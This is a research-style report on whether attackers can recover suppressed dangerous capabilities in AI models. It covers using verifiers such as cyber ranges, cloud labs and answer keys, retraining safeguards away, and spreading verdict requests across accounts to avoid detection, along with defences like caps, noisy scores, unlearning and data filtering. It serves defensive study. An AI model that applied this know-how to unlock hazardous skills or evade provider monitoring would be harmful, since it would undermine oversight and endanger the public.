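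In another of their experiments, the questions were strings of random tokens, and only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem remained. In some runs, scores on real problems still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, scores barely changed. It seems that making a model practise responding as it would to a real task can be enough to bring out a skill that is already easy to elicit. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unsettled, because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules.

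An adversary could exploit even an erratic method by running it several times and using a verifier to pick the best result. Testing eight runs on 20 questions each takes only 160 verdicts, which would usually be enough to tell a run that scores 60% from one that scores 13.5%. By comparison, Greenblatt and colleagues used about 30,000 verdicts for training.

This worked only where the skill was already close to usable. Mao and colleagues also trained an earlier snapshot that started at 2.5% accuracy, which is closer to where a well-suppressed model would start. Correct rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 79.5 percentage points, and random rewards raised it by 4.3.

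### What withholding a verifier achieves

None of these experiments on substitute rewards used a model with a deliberately suppressed skill, dangerous or otherwise. The closest evidence is the slight gain that Greenblatt and colleagues sometimes saw after training locked models without any verdicts. Anyone who claims that withholding verifiers will or won't stop recovery is extrapolating from experiments on models whose mathematical ability had not been suppressed.

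The extrapolation suggests that withholding verifiers probably offers little protection if the suppression is shallow, meaning the right answer is the most common one once refusals are removed, or if answers can be checked by reasoning alone. It should protect much better when the model consistently gives the same wrong answer and correctness depends on facts that no available judge has. Even then, the defender has to withhold nearly all the verdicts, because a few hundred, far fewer than training on verdicts alone would take, could be enough to choose between training runs or test whether a judge is reliable.

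Researchers could use password-locked models to test directly, with harmless skills, whether training without an outside verifier recovers a suppressed capability. They could train the models using votes, coherence labels, judges and random rewards, then compare the results with the score the models get when given the password. They should also count every true verdict used to choose settings or pick the best run, because an adversary would have to obtain those verdicts too.

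## Which dangerous domains supply a usable verifier

Researchers who build a locked test model can pick a skill that is easy to check, such as mathematics, but an attacker is limited to the checks available in the dangerous domain. For hacking, the check may be a program on the attacker's own laptop, while for biology it may be weeks of work in someone else's laboratory. Defenders can withhold verdicts only in domains where they control the checks.

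A verifier's usefulness to an attacker depends on who controls it, how much each verdict costs, how long each takes, how often the verifier is wrong, and whether it gives partial credit for near misses. The ratings in this table are rough. The cost column covers only checking an answer, and producing one can cost far more.

| Verifier | Who controls it | Cost per verdict | Delay | Errors | Partial credit |
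|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying a cryptographic key | Anyone with the encrypted data | Almost nothing | Under a second | Practically none | Usually none |
| Attacking a private copy of a system | Anyone who can get the software | Low | Seconds to hours | Few, if the copy matches the target | Often |
| Attacking a live system | The system's owner | Little money, but a risk of detection | Seconds to days | Some, because defences change | Sometimes |
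| Predicting toxicity by computer | Anyone with the program | Almost nothing | Seconds | Many, especially for unfamiliar molecules | Yes, a score |
| Testing a chemical in a laboratory | Laboratories and their suppliers | High | Days or longer | Some | Yes, a measurement |
| Public biology questions | Anyone | Almost nothing | Seconds | Some, from flawed questions or graders | Sometimes |
| Restricted biology questions | Whoever holds the key | Almost nothing for the holder | Seconds | Some, for the same reasons | Sometimes |
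| Biology experiments | Laboratory operators | High | Days to months | Many in single runs | Usually, a measurement |

### Keys that check themselves

Someone who thinks they have found the key to an encrypted file can check it by trying to decrypt the file. If they already know 16 characters of the original text and the key is 128 bits long, a wrong key reproduces those characters with a probability of about 3 in 10^39, so the false-positive rate is effectively zero. Factoring a large number, which would break some widely used encryption, is just as easy to check by multiplying the proposed factors.

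Nobody can withhold this verifier, because checking a key takes only arithmetic. The verifier alone is of little help to an attacker, since a 128-bit key is like Angluin's hidden string and guessing it blindly takes about 10^38 verdicts. The danger comes from a model that can find a mistake in the design or use of the encryption, which raises α from practically zero to a level where the attacker needs a feasible number of verdicts.

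Security competitions publish exercises for that skill, called "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a small system to find a hidden string (the flag). Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained an OpenAI model on 264 of them, covering cryptography, flaws in web applications and several other subjects, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

A correct flag doesn't prove that the model has the skill, because solutions to many old challenges are online. Wallace and colleagues gave their model a web browser, so they blocked every site they could find that carried solutions, and pages that contained the flag. An attacker who didn't block these pages might train the model to look up flags instead of solving the challenges.

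### Simulated networks

A computer network can also serve as a verifier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks for models to attack. No expert has to judge the outcome, because the model either takes control of the network or doesn't. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest range so far. Its builders gave it stronger security than an earlier range and planted no weakness for the models to find.

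In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, so they were using feedback from the network throughout each run.

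AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure the skill that the safeguards are supposed to block in the public versions and that an attacker would want to recover. The results somewhat overstate this skill because a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and nobody was defending the network.

Nearly all the cost of an attempt comes from the run itself, because checking the result is almost free. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, down from 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 each, the 32,000 attempts in Greenblatt and colleagues' expert iteration would cost about $5.4 million. An attacker would do better to train on small exercises and save full networks for the final test.

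Ranges can give partial credit if their builders know the attack route. An earlier AISI range, The Last Ones, divides an attack into 32 steps. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed all 32 in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The seven failures must have averaged about 18 steps, but scoring only the outcome would have given each a zero. Zero Energy is presumably harder to score by steps, because nobody built in an attack route that could be divided into them.

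AISI can keep Zero Energy private. It took five months to design, build and secure, with help from a security firm and a review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), so few attackers could build an equivalent. But companies run software that anyone can buy or download, and an attacker can install the same programs and test attacks on them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes similar tests on real software and hardware, with concrete security goals. GPT-5.6 Sol met 17% of the goals rated "Hard" and GPT-6 Astra met 39%, but neither met any rated "Elite", the top category.

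Withholding these verdicts would mean withholding the software, or the means to test it. Defenders need both to find their own weaknesses.

### Copies and live targets

An attacker trying to break into a particular company eventually has to attack the real system, where failed attempts can raise an alarm. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. They thought a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts in a sandbox, for example when searching open-source code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

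Monitoring a system limits how many verdicts an attacker can get from it, even if the owner can't stop it from responding to strangers. A small chance of detecting each failed attempt is enough. If defenders notice 1% of failed attempts, an attacker has about a 2.5% chance of making 367 of them unnoticed. That chance rises to 69% if defenders notice only 0.1%.

An attacker who practises on a copy of the target system avoids detection but reintroduces verifier error, because the real system may have different settings, extra software or alert staff. An attack that works on the copy can therefore fail on the target. In defensive work too, a high benchmark score does not necessarily lead to finding and fixing real vulnerabilities, according to DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a British government account of using AI models to search public bodies' code for flaws.

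### Predicted toxicity

In chemistry, the easiest way to check a candidate molecule is to use a program that predicts its properties from its structure. Drug developers use toxicity predictors to discard harmful candidates before anyone makes them. In 2022, researchers showed that they could redirect a drug-design program to seek molecules with high predicted toxicity. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, reports that the program proposed tens of thousands in under six hours. The researchers published the result as a warning and withheld operational details.

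Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. The review concludes that the demonstration showed how easily someone could redirect such a program, but provided no evidence of how toxic the proposed molecules were. All of the program's feedback, tens of thousands of verdicts, came from a predictor rather than laboratory tests.

A predictor's errors are fixed, and searching for the highest scores favors molecules whose scores are too high. Suppose each score is the sum of a true value and an independent error, both following a bell curve with the same spread. Then, on average, only half of a top candidate's lead over the rest is real. A larger search finds higher scores, but the proportion stays the same. The models that Egashira and colleagues trained showed a more severe version of this problem, as they learned to exploit their verifier's flaws.

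A toxicity score doesn't measure whether anyone could make the molecule, so controls on materials, equipment and laboratories can still help, however accurate the predictors become. Restricting the predictors would be harder to justify, because people normally use them to make medicines safer and many already have them.

### Biology questions

In biology, a verifier can check an answer against an answer key or by experiment. Some benchmarks have public answer keys, including WMDP, whose biology questions Jang and colleagues used, and LAB-Bench, which tests research skills. A public answer key helps an attacker only if training on it improves the model's answers to other questions.

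Evaluators keep other answer keys private, partly so that models cannot learn the answers in advance. For one test, Wallace and colleagues asked experts with doctorates to write up laboratory procedures that they had used and that were not online. The experts then wrote three questions about each procedure. After quality checks, 52 procedures and 156 questions remained.

Private keys based on new experiments are smaller still. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, a test built from 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model estimates how likely each experiment is to support a given hypothesis. Twenty-one yes-or-no results carry at most 21 bits, so a leak would give an attacker very little to train on. Such a small test also gives the evaluator an imprecise score. If a model made a yes-or-no prediction for each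 experiment, with a 60% chance of being right each time, its score would typically be off by about 11 percentage points through chance alone.

Answer keys and graders also contain errors. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods and asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can spot mistakes in laboratory procedures. An earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. For questions with long answers, Wallace and colleagues used a language model to grade each answer against a detailed rubric, so the grades are subject to the weaknesses of model judges.

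A model that can answer such questions may not be able to do the work. Most of Wallace and colleagues' tests were harmless stand-ins for steps they expected to be bottlenecks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes automated tests from expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model, and from human uplift trials, which compare how well people perform with and without access to a model. Uplift trials come closest to measuring real-world help, but each one produces a single noisy comparison, and nobody could run the thousands needed to train a model.

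Test scores can still show whether a model has a skill to recover. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with and without safeguards. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable across SecureBio's biology benchmarks, with mixed results compared with earlier models and no distinct jump. The skill these benchmarks measure was therefore in the weights, and safeguards determined how much of it users could reach.

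### Laboratory results

In *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks show how AI can accelerate scientific discovery*, Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, calls designing the best experiment a "hard-hard problem" because a solution is difficult both to generate and to verify.

Automated laboratories reduce the labour of verification. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo Bioworks' "cloud laboratory", where robots carry out work that customers order through software. GPT-5 had the harmless task of finding a cheaper mixture for making a fluorescent protein. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, and the best mixtures cut the cost of making the protein by 40%.

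That is slightly more than the 32,000 verdicts Greenblatt and colleagues used to unlock a model, but the laboratory returned its results in only six rounds. According to R&D World, the whole project took six months, or about a month per round. Greenblatt and colleagues' expert iteration used 50 rounds, which would take more than four years at that pace. An attacker could run fewer, larger rounds, but the model would then have fewer chances to improve its proposals.

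The task also suited automation unusually well. Researchers can measure the protein the same day, and the amount gives a graded score that registers partial success. But OpenAI notes that single experiments are noisy and that patterns emerged only at scale. The 580 plates, with 384 wells each, have room for about six wells per mixture. People still had to improve the procedures and handle the chemicals, and the gains have yet to be shown to carry over to other proteins.

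Computer-based substitutes are faster but less reliable. Turner describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra worked through laboratory tasks in simulation, where results can be no more accurate than the simulation. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that programs cannot yet reliably predict what a biological design will do. They raise this as a problem for defenders, who cannot screen a model's output for danger if no program can recognise it. It also limits attackers, who lack a dependable program for checking which designs work.

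### Who may order experiments

The operator of a cloud laboratory controls the feedback it returns and can refuse an order or a customer. In the GPT-5 project, an automatic check rejected experiments that the robots could not physically carry out. Screening for danger is a separate task that requires someone who understands the experiment's purpose.

Existing export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and knowledge to other countries. *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) discusses cloud laboratories as a new kind of business that poses challenges for these controls. One difficulty is that a customer abroad may receive only data, so customs has no parcel to inspect.

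Two proposals from early 2026 call for checks on users' identity and purpose, but for biological AI tools rather than laboratories. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends tiers of access based on the tool's risk and gives guidance on judging whether a user is legitimate. Feldman, Feldman and Anton propose three tiers modelled on the customer checks that banks use against money laundering. Neither proposal is binding. The checks a cloud laboratory must make before accepting an order in 2026 depend on the law where it operates and on its own policies.

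### OpenAI's worst-case test

Of the published studies, the one by Wallace and colleagues comes closest to simulating a well-funded attacker who uses these verifiers. Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, they tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They mostly used reinforcement learning, and assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

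They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. A verifier for this only has to recognise compliance, which takes no knowledge of biology. If refusal is the only thing suppressing a skill, an attacker can therefore recover the skill without any feedback on whether answers are correct.

For biology, the researchers then trained the model to use a web browser while answering questions with known answers from public and internal sets. They also had another model, o3, insert errors into existing laboratory procedures, which produced more questions with known answers. For cybersecurity, the model practised on the 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

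The model's biology scores rose substantially on many tests. It scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and below it on the others. On SecureBio's tests, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It remained worse than experts at finding errors in procedures, despite extra training on that skill. Taking the majority answer from many attempts didn't help on the multiple-choice test where it was tried.

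Cybersecurity scores barely changed. The gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and every model scored zero in the cyber ranges without hints. Training on another model's successful solutions didn't help either, so a lack of verifier feedback was not the main obstacle.

Cybersecurity, the domain with the better verifier, therefore showed the smaller gain. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. In cybersecurity the model had never refused the test tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help. It failed because it managed time badly, had trouble with its tools and stopped too soon, and 264 exercises didn't fix these problems. A good verifier helps an attacker most when the model already has the skill.

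OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" capability in either domain. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. METR, which reviewed the methods under a nondisclosure agreement, made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI told METR that it had internal thresholds for "High" in biology and chemistry but did not share them, so outsiders cannot check how close the model came.

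Wallace and colleagues also studied how capable an attacker could make the model, which is a different question from how few verdicts the attacker would need. They list further reasons why they may have underestimated the worst case, including small training sets and simple tools.

### What has changed since 2025

Testing a model after hostile retraining is now a standard recommendation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls it necessary before releasing weights, and adds that current safeguards typically fail across the range of changes someone with the weights could make.

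Some developers of specialised biology models, which learn from biological data such as genetic sequences, leave hazardous material out of the training set. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that the internal activity of one filtered model could still be used to make some hazardous predictions about as well as that of a model trained without filtering. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters adversaries but doesn't block them, since they can retrain an open model on public data. It adds that coding assistants are reducing the expertise this requires. In these cases the attacker relies mainly on data, so withholding a verifier's verdicts would not address the problem.

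In cybersecurity, models have overtaken the 2025 result. In July 2026, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took an official British and American test of whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a complete attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

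Open models have improved since then, but so have closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, matched Anthropic's June model, Claude Mythos 5, on three new ranges, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in this field, and its later results suggest the gap has broadly held. Anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot recall it. An attacker who wants help with hacking may therefore find it easier to wait a few months for an open model than to unlock a closed one. The attacker can then check the open model's work on a private copy of the target software.

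## Limiting the feedback an attacker receives

A defender who can't keep a verifier out of an attacker's hands may still be able to make it less useful by limiting how many verdicts the attacker gets, how much each one reveals, or how reliable it is. These measures work only if whoever runs the verifier or the model cooperates. The developer can also lower the starting odds α before release, which is the only protection left once the weights are public and the attacker has their own verifier.

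### Capping the number of verdicts

Suppose recovery takes 30,000 verdicts, about as many as Greenblatt and colleagues used, and a provider allows each account 100 a day. An attacker would need 300 days with one account but only six days with fifty.

The cap therefore depends on the provider noticing that fifty accounts belong to one person. Identity checks make each extra account harder to get. Providers can also look for linked queries, such as several accounts working through the same list of problems.

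Spreading the work over fifty accounts leaves the chance of being noticed unchanged, because both attacks take 300 account-days. If each account has a 2% chance per day of being noticed, either attack has about a 0.2% chance of finishing unnoticed. If the provider closes only the accounts it notices, the attacker with fifty loses about one a day and still finishes on the seventh day. But if the provider can trace one account to the other 49 and close them all, the attack has a 64% chance of ending on the first day.

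A cap based on the figure of 30,000 may also be too high. On tasks with long answers, one good demonstration often restored about as much of a locked skill as the full series of verdicts. An attacker can use an accepted answer as a demonstration, and at an α of 2% finding one takes 50 verdicts on average, or half a day's allowance. This might not work, because demonstrations from weaker models often left the locked models well below full strength, and a suppressed model's rare successes may be no better. Even so, an attacker may still be able to find a few good answers under a cap low enough to prevent training.

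Caps work only if the attacker depends on someone else for the model or the verifier. A provider that hosts the model can count its answers, even if the attacker checks them independently. If the attacker has the weights but needs a laboratory to test each proposal, the laboratory can count orders. But if the attacker has the weights and can check answers on their own computer, as in much of cybersecurity, nobody else can count or limit the verdicts.

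### Coarser and rarer scores

Machine-learning competitions face a harmless version of this problem, because contestants can infer hidden labels from precise scores. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder mechanism to report progress while revealing much less about the labels. It compares each submission with that contestant's previous best. If the new score is better by more than a fixed margin η, the contestant sees it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise the contestant sees the old score again.

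With a margin η of one percentage point, the displayed score can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions the contestant makes. *The Ladder* shows that (1/η + 2) log₂(4k/η) bits are enough to describe all the replies to k submissions. At this margin, that is about 1,900 bits for 1,000 submissions and 2,900 for a million.

Because the replies reveal so little, the displayed score stays close to the truth. With n test items and a well-chosen margin, it is very likely to be within about this distance of the contestant's best true score, ignoring constants:

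error ≈ (log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

On an ordinary leaderboard, a contestant who combines many random submissions can push the error up to about √(k/n), which grows much faster with k than the error under the Ladder. The Ladder also has little effect on honest contestants. Blum and Hardt rescored 1,785 submissions from a real competition using a version that sets its own margin, and the rankings barely changed.

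*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* later showed that this self-adjusting version is vulnerable to a simple attack. The fixed-margin version is more resistant, but its guarantee weakens as a contestant adds accounts, because the bound on the error grows with the cube root of their number. With fifty accounts, the bound is about 3.7 times as large as with one. A contestant who opens a new account for every submission bypasses the mechanism entirely. Publishing only exact ranks instead of scores doesn't solve the problem, because a contestant with two accounts could still work out every answer.

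A government or developer could use the Ladder to run a private test of dangerous skills, but such tests are usually too small. According to the same paper, precision of ten percentage points requires about 1,000 test items, and one point requires about a million. Wallace and colleagues' private laboratory test has 156 questions, which gives an error of about 19 points under the cube-root formula, even before counting the logarithm.

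Even with a larger test, the Ladder would show an attacker when they had unlocked a model. It is designed to stop contestants from faking progress while still reporting real progress, and unlocking a model is real progress. The attacker could hardly use the Ladder to train a model, because an occasional rounded score doesn't show which answers were right. But they could submit several retrained versions and find out which one worked.

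The "reusable holdout" has a similar limitation. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed it for scientists who test one idea after another on the same data. The scientist can explore a training set freely but can consult a second, hidden set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For example, the scientist might ask how accurate a model is. The algorithm computes the accuracy on both sets and does one of two things:

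- If the results are close, it returns the training-set figure, which the scientist could have calculated anyway.
- If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the hidden-set figure with fresh noise added and deducts one from a budget B. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose the scientist asks m questions and wants every answer to be within τ of the truth, with a chance of failure of at most β. Apart from constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the hidden set then needs this many items:

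n ≈ √B × ln(m/β)/τ²

The number of questions can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, but the budget can grow only with the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) criticises this quadratic limit and proposes an alternative that covers a wider range of hypotheses. The theorem also has large constants. For 1,000 questions, a budget of 10, a tolerance of ten percentage points and a 5% chance of failure, it requires about 17 million items, although a real system might need far fewer.

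Thresholdout reduces the budget when a model's scores differ noticeably between the training set and the hidden one, usually because the model has overfitted. A model that has actually recovered a skill should score about equally well on both, so the attacker could keep getting confirmation without using up the budget. The operator would also have to publish a training set with answers, which for a dangerous skill would itself help the attacker.

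Dwork and colleagues' second algorithm, SparseValidate, is easier to adapt. It answers yes-or-no questions about the hidden set and stops after a fixed number of yeses. If it allows 1,000 questions but only three yeses, there are about 167 million possible series of replies, so the replies carry at most about 27 bits. A test operator could let people ask only whether a model exceeds a danger threshold, and investigate the account at the first yes. That would limit the leak and alert the operator, but by then the attacker would know that the model works.

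Providers can also hide information about the model. Kaneko and Baldwin argue that providers should weigh the benefits of showing a model's reasoning and token probabilities against the help this gives attackers. Hiding this information also keeps it from auditors.

### False replies

A provider could also deliberately add errors to its verdicts. Suppose it flips 20% of them, which gives a Youden's index J of 0.6, and α is 1/1000. An answer that passes once has only a 0.4% chance of being right. But if the errors are independent each time, the attacker can keep resubmitting the answer, and once acceptances outnumber rejections by nine, it is more than 99% likely to be right.

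If the verifier's errors are consistent, the same answer always gets the same verdict, so resubmitting it reveals nothing new. About 200 of every 1,000 wrong answers then pass every time, and the attacker needs another check to tell the right answer from them. But the verifier has to recognise the same answer when it is reworded, or each rewording will get a new chance of error.

Consistent errors protect single answers better than they protect a whole skill, because training averages over many prompts and randomly scattered errors largely cancel out. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, an answer key that was 10% wrong did little harm to training. Egashira and colleagues showed that errors a model can learn to trigger do far more damage. A provider could plant such a flaw, but it would also ruin honest customers' models.

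A verifier that returns false results is of little use to honest users. A chemist who pays for measurements needs accurate ones, and a laboratory that falsified results would lose its customers. Providers could send false results only to suspected attackers, but they would have to identify those attackers first, and they would sometimes mislead an innocent researcher.

Auditors need accurate verdicts to find hidden skills. Suppose an auditor is testing a model for a skill with an α of 2%, on a task where lucky guesses are practically impossible. With a perfect verifier, 149 tries give a 95% chance of at least one acceptance if the model has the skill, and a single acceptance is enough to show that it does. If the verifier consistently flips 5% of its verdicts, a model without the skill passes 5% of the time and a model with it passes 6.8%. Telling them apart with 95% reliability takes about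 1,800 tries, twelve times as many. If the verifier's errors were independent on each check, both the auditor and an attacker could recheck accepted answers.

Caps also slow auditors down. The most convincing way to show that a skill cannot be recovered is to try hard to recover it, and at 100 verdicts a day an auditor's attempt takes the same 300 days as an attacker's. An auditor may need even more verdicts, because one failed attempt is weak evidence that the skill cannot be recovered. Providers can exempt auditors from the cap, but attackers would then have a strong reason to steal an auditor's account.

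### Screening training jobs

A fine-tuning service gives the provider more to inspect, because the customer hands over the prompts and the grader. An automatic screen like OpenAI's should catch prompts about nerve agents or a grader that contains a list of dangerous answers. The provider can't tell the subject from a grader that only compares two numbers, so it has to read the grader and the prompts together.

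Some jobs might look harmless and still recover a dangerous skill, because demonstrations from one subject often unlocked skills in others in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments. Inspecting the prompts and grader would not reveal this, so the provider would have to test the retrained model on the suppressed skill with its own private verifier. If customers can download the weights, the provider has to run this test before the download, because it loses control of the model afterwards.

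### Lowering the starting odds

Unlearning lowers α with the fewest resources, but further training usually reverses it quickly. Newer methods may hold up better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that an addition to existing methods reduced how much hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge models regained when retrained, with little effect on their general abilities.

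Lee and colleagues make unlearning last longer by distilling the unlearned model, which means training a new network with random starting weights to copy its outputs. The new network therefore doesn't inherit the weights that held the skill. In tests on Korean and arithmetic, these copies relearned the skill much more slowly than the unlearned models, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The copies relearned it faster when the original unlearning had been poor.

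Distilling into a completely new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights with random noise and then repairs the model by training it to copy its earlier outputs:

damaged weights = (1 − s) × unlearned weights + s × noise

Increasing s makes the skill harder to relearn, but repairing the model then takes more computing power. At its strongest setting, UNDO made the model as resistant to retraining as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. UNDO used 60–80% of the computing power needed to train from scratch and required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

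The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model that Lee and colleagues had not trained themselves. UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge but lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by 4.88% on average, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little. They used text equal to 0.015% of its original training data, compared with 20–35% in the smaller experiments.

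### Filtering before training

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) kept a model from learning hazardous biology by filtering its training data. The strict filter discarded any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and could restore harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

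Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that had some biology filtered out, then tried to teach them the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Training on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the other safeguards, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text.

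However, the filtered models still did well on hazardous questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied such passages. O'Brien and colleagues also mixed deliberately false biology into the training data, but this gave no clear improvement over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions.

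Later work has tried more precise filters. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases rather than whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. Their largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much text after token filtering as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering.

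All filters miss some hazardous text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as hazardous updates only that part, which they delete after training. Much of what the model learns from unlabelled hazardous text also ends up in that part, so the method tolerates labelling errors better than filtering does. It slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%.

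Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filter documents containing the unwanted knowledge out of the training text, and after every 50 training steps they take one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of those documents. The extra step became more effective as models grew. Regaining the knowledge took three times as much text as after filtering alone in their smallest model, and 20 times as much in their largest, which had about a billion parameters.

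The table shows how much text on the removed subject it took to make each model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model does.

| Defence | Shilov and colleagues, biology | Glarou and Jaggi, medicine (largest model) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 13 million tokens | 0.15 million (after filtering) |
| Filtering documents | 85–92 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering words and phrases | Not tested | 0.23 million |
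| Deleting a reserved part of the network | 92 million | Not tested |
| Filtering plus suppression during training | Not tested | 2.09 million |

The two columns differ by a factor of about 90 for unlearning and about 900 for filtering documents, so only comparisons within a column are very informative. Those comparisons also give different results. Filtering has a large advantage over unlearning for Shilov and colleagues, but Glarou and Jaggi's unlearned model took slightly more text than their filtered one, partly because they had applied unlearning on top of filtering.

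Training on any of these amounts is cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) left viral proteins out of the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. Training on the missing sequences then restored the lost performance and cost no more than about $80 in computing time, even for the largest model. They estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. This estimate assumes that the attacker has suitable data and knows how to retrain a model, and getting the data and skills may be harder than covering the cost.

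Filtering should be much more effective against an attacker who has only verdicts. All of these retraining attacks used text containing the missing knowledge. Without such text, a model that never learned an obscure fact can do little better than guess it, and the number of verdicts needed can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored at chance level when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. But a verdict-only attack might still work for skills that a model can piece together from permitted knowledge, which these experiments did not test.

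### Giving trusted users the full skill

Filtering takes a skill away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to give different users different skills from one model. They add a small module to the network for each sensitive field, such as virology or cybersecurity. Text from that field always updates its module but updates the shared network only some of the time. With the module switched off, the model behaves much like one trained without that text.

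The method produced five versions of a model for about a fifth of the cost of five separate training runs. With a module off, the model resisted retraining about as well as a filtered model and much better than an unlearned one. But Roland and colleagues tested this with only about half a million tokens of text, and they expect an attacker with much more text to recover part of the skill. Anyone who stole the complete weights would also get the modules.

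O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement for hosted models that makes use of the weakness of filtering. The provider trains a filtered model and lets only trusted users connect it to a database of the sensitive material.

Either approach would let vetted researchers use the skill without giving it to the public. Auditors would still have to attack the public version to find out whether it really lacks the skill, and they could need as many verdicts as a real attacker.
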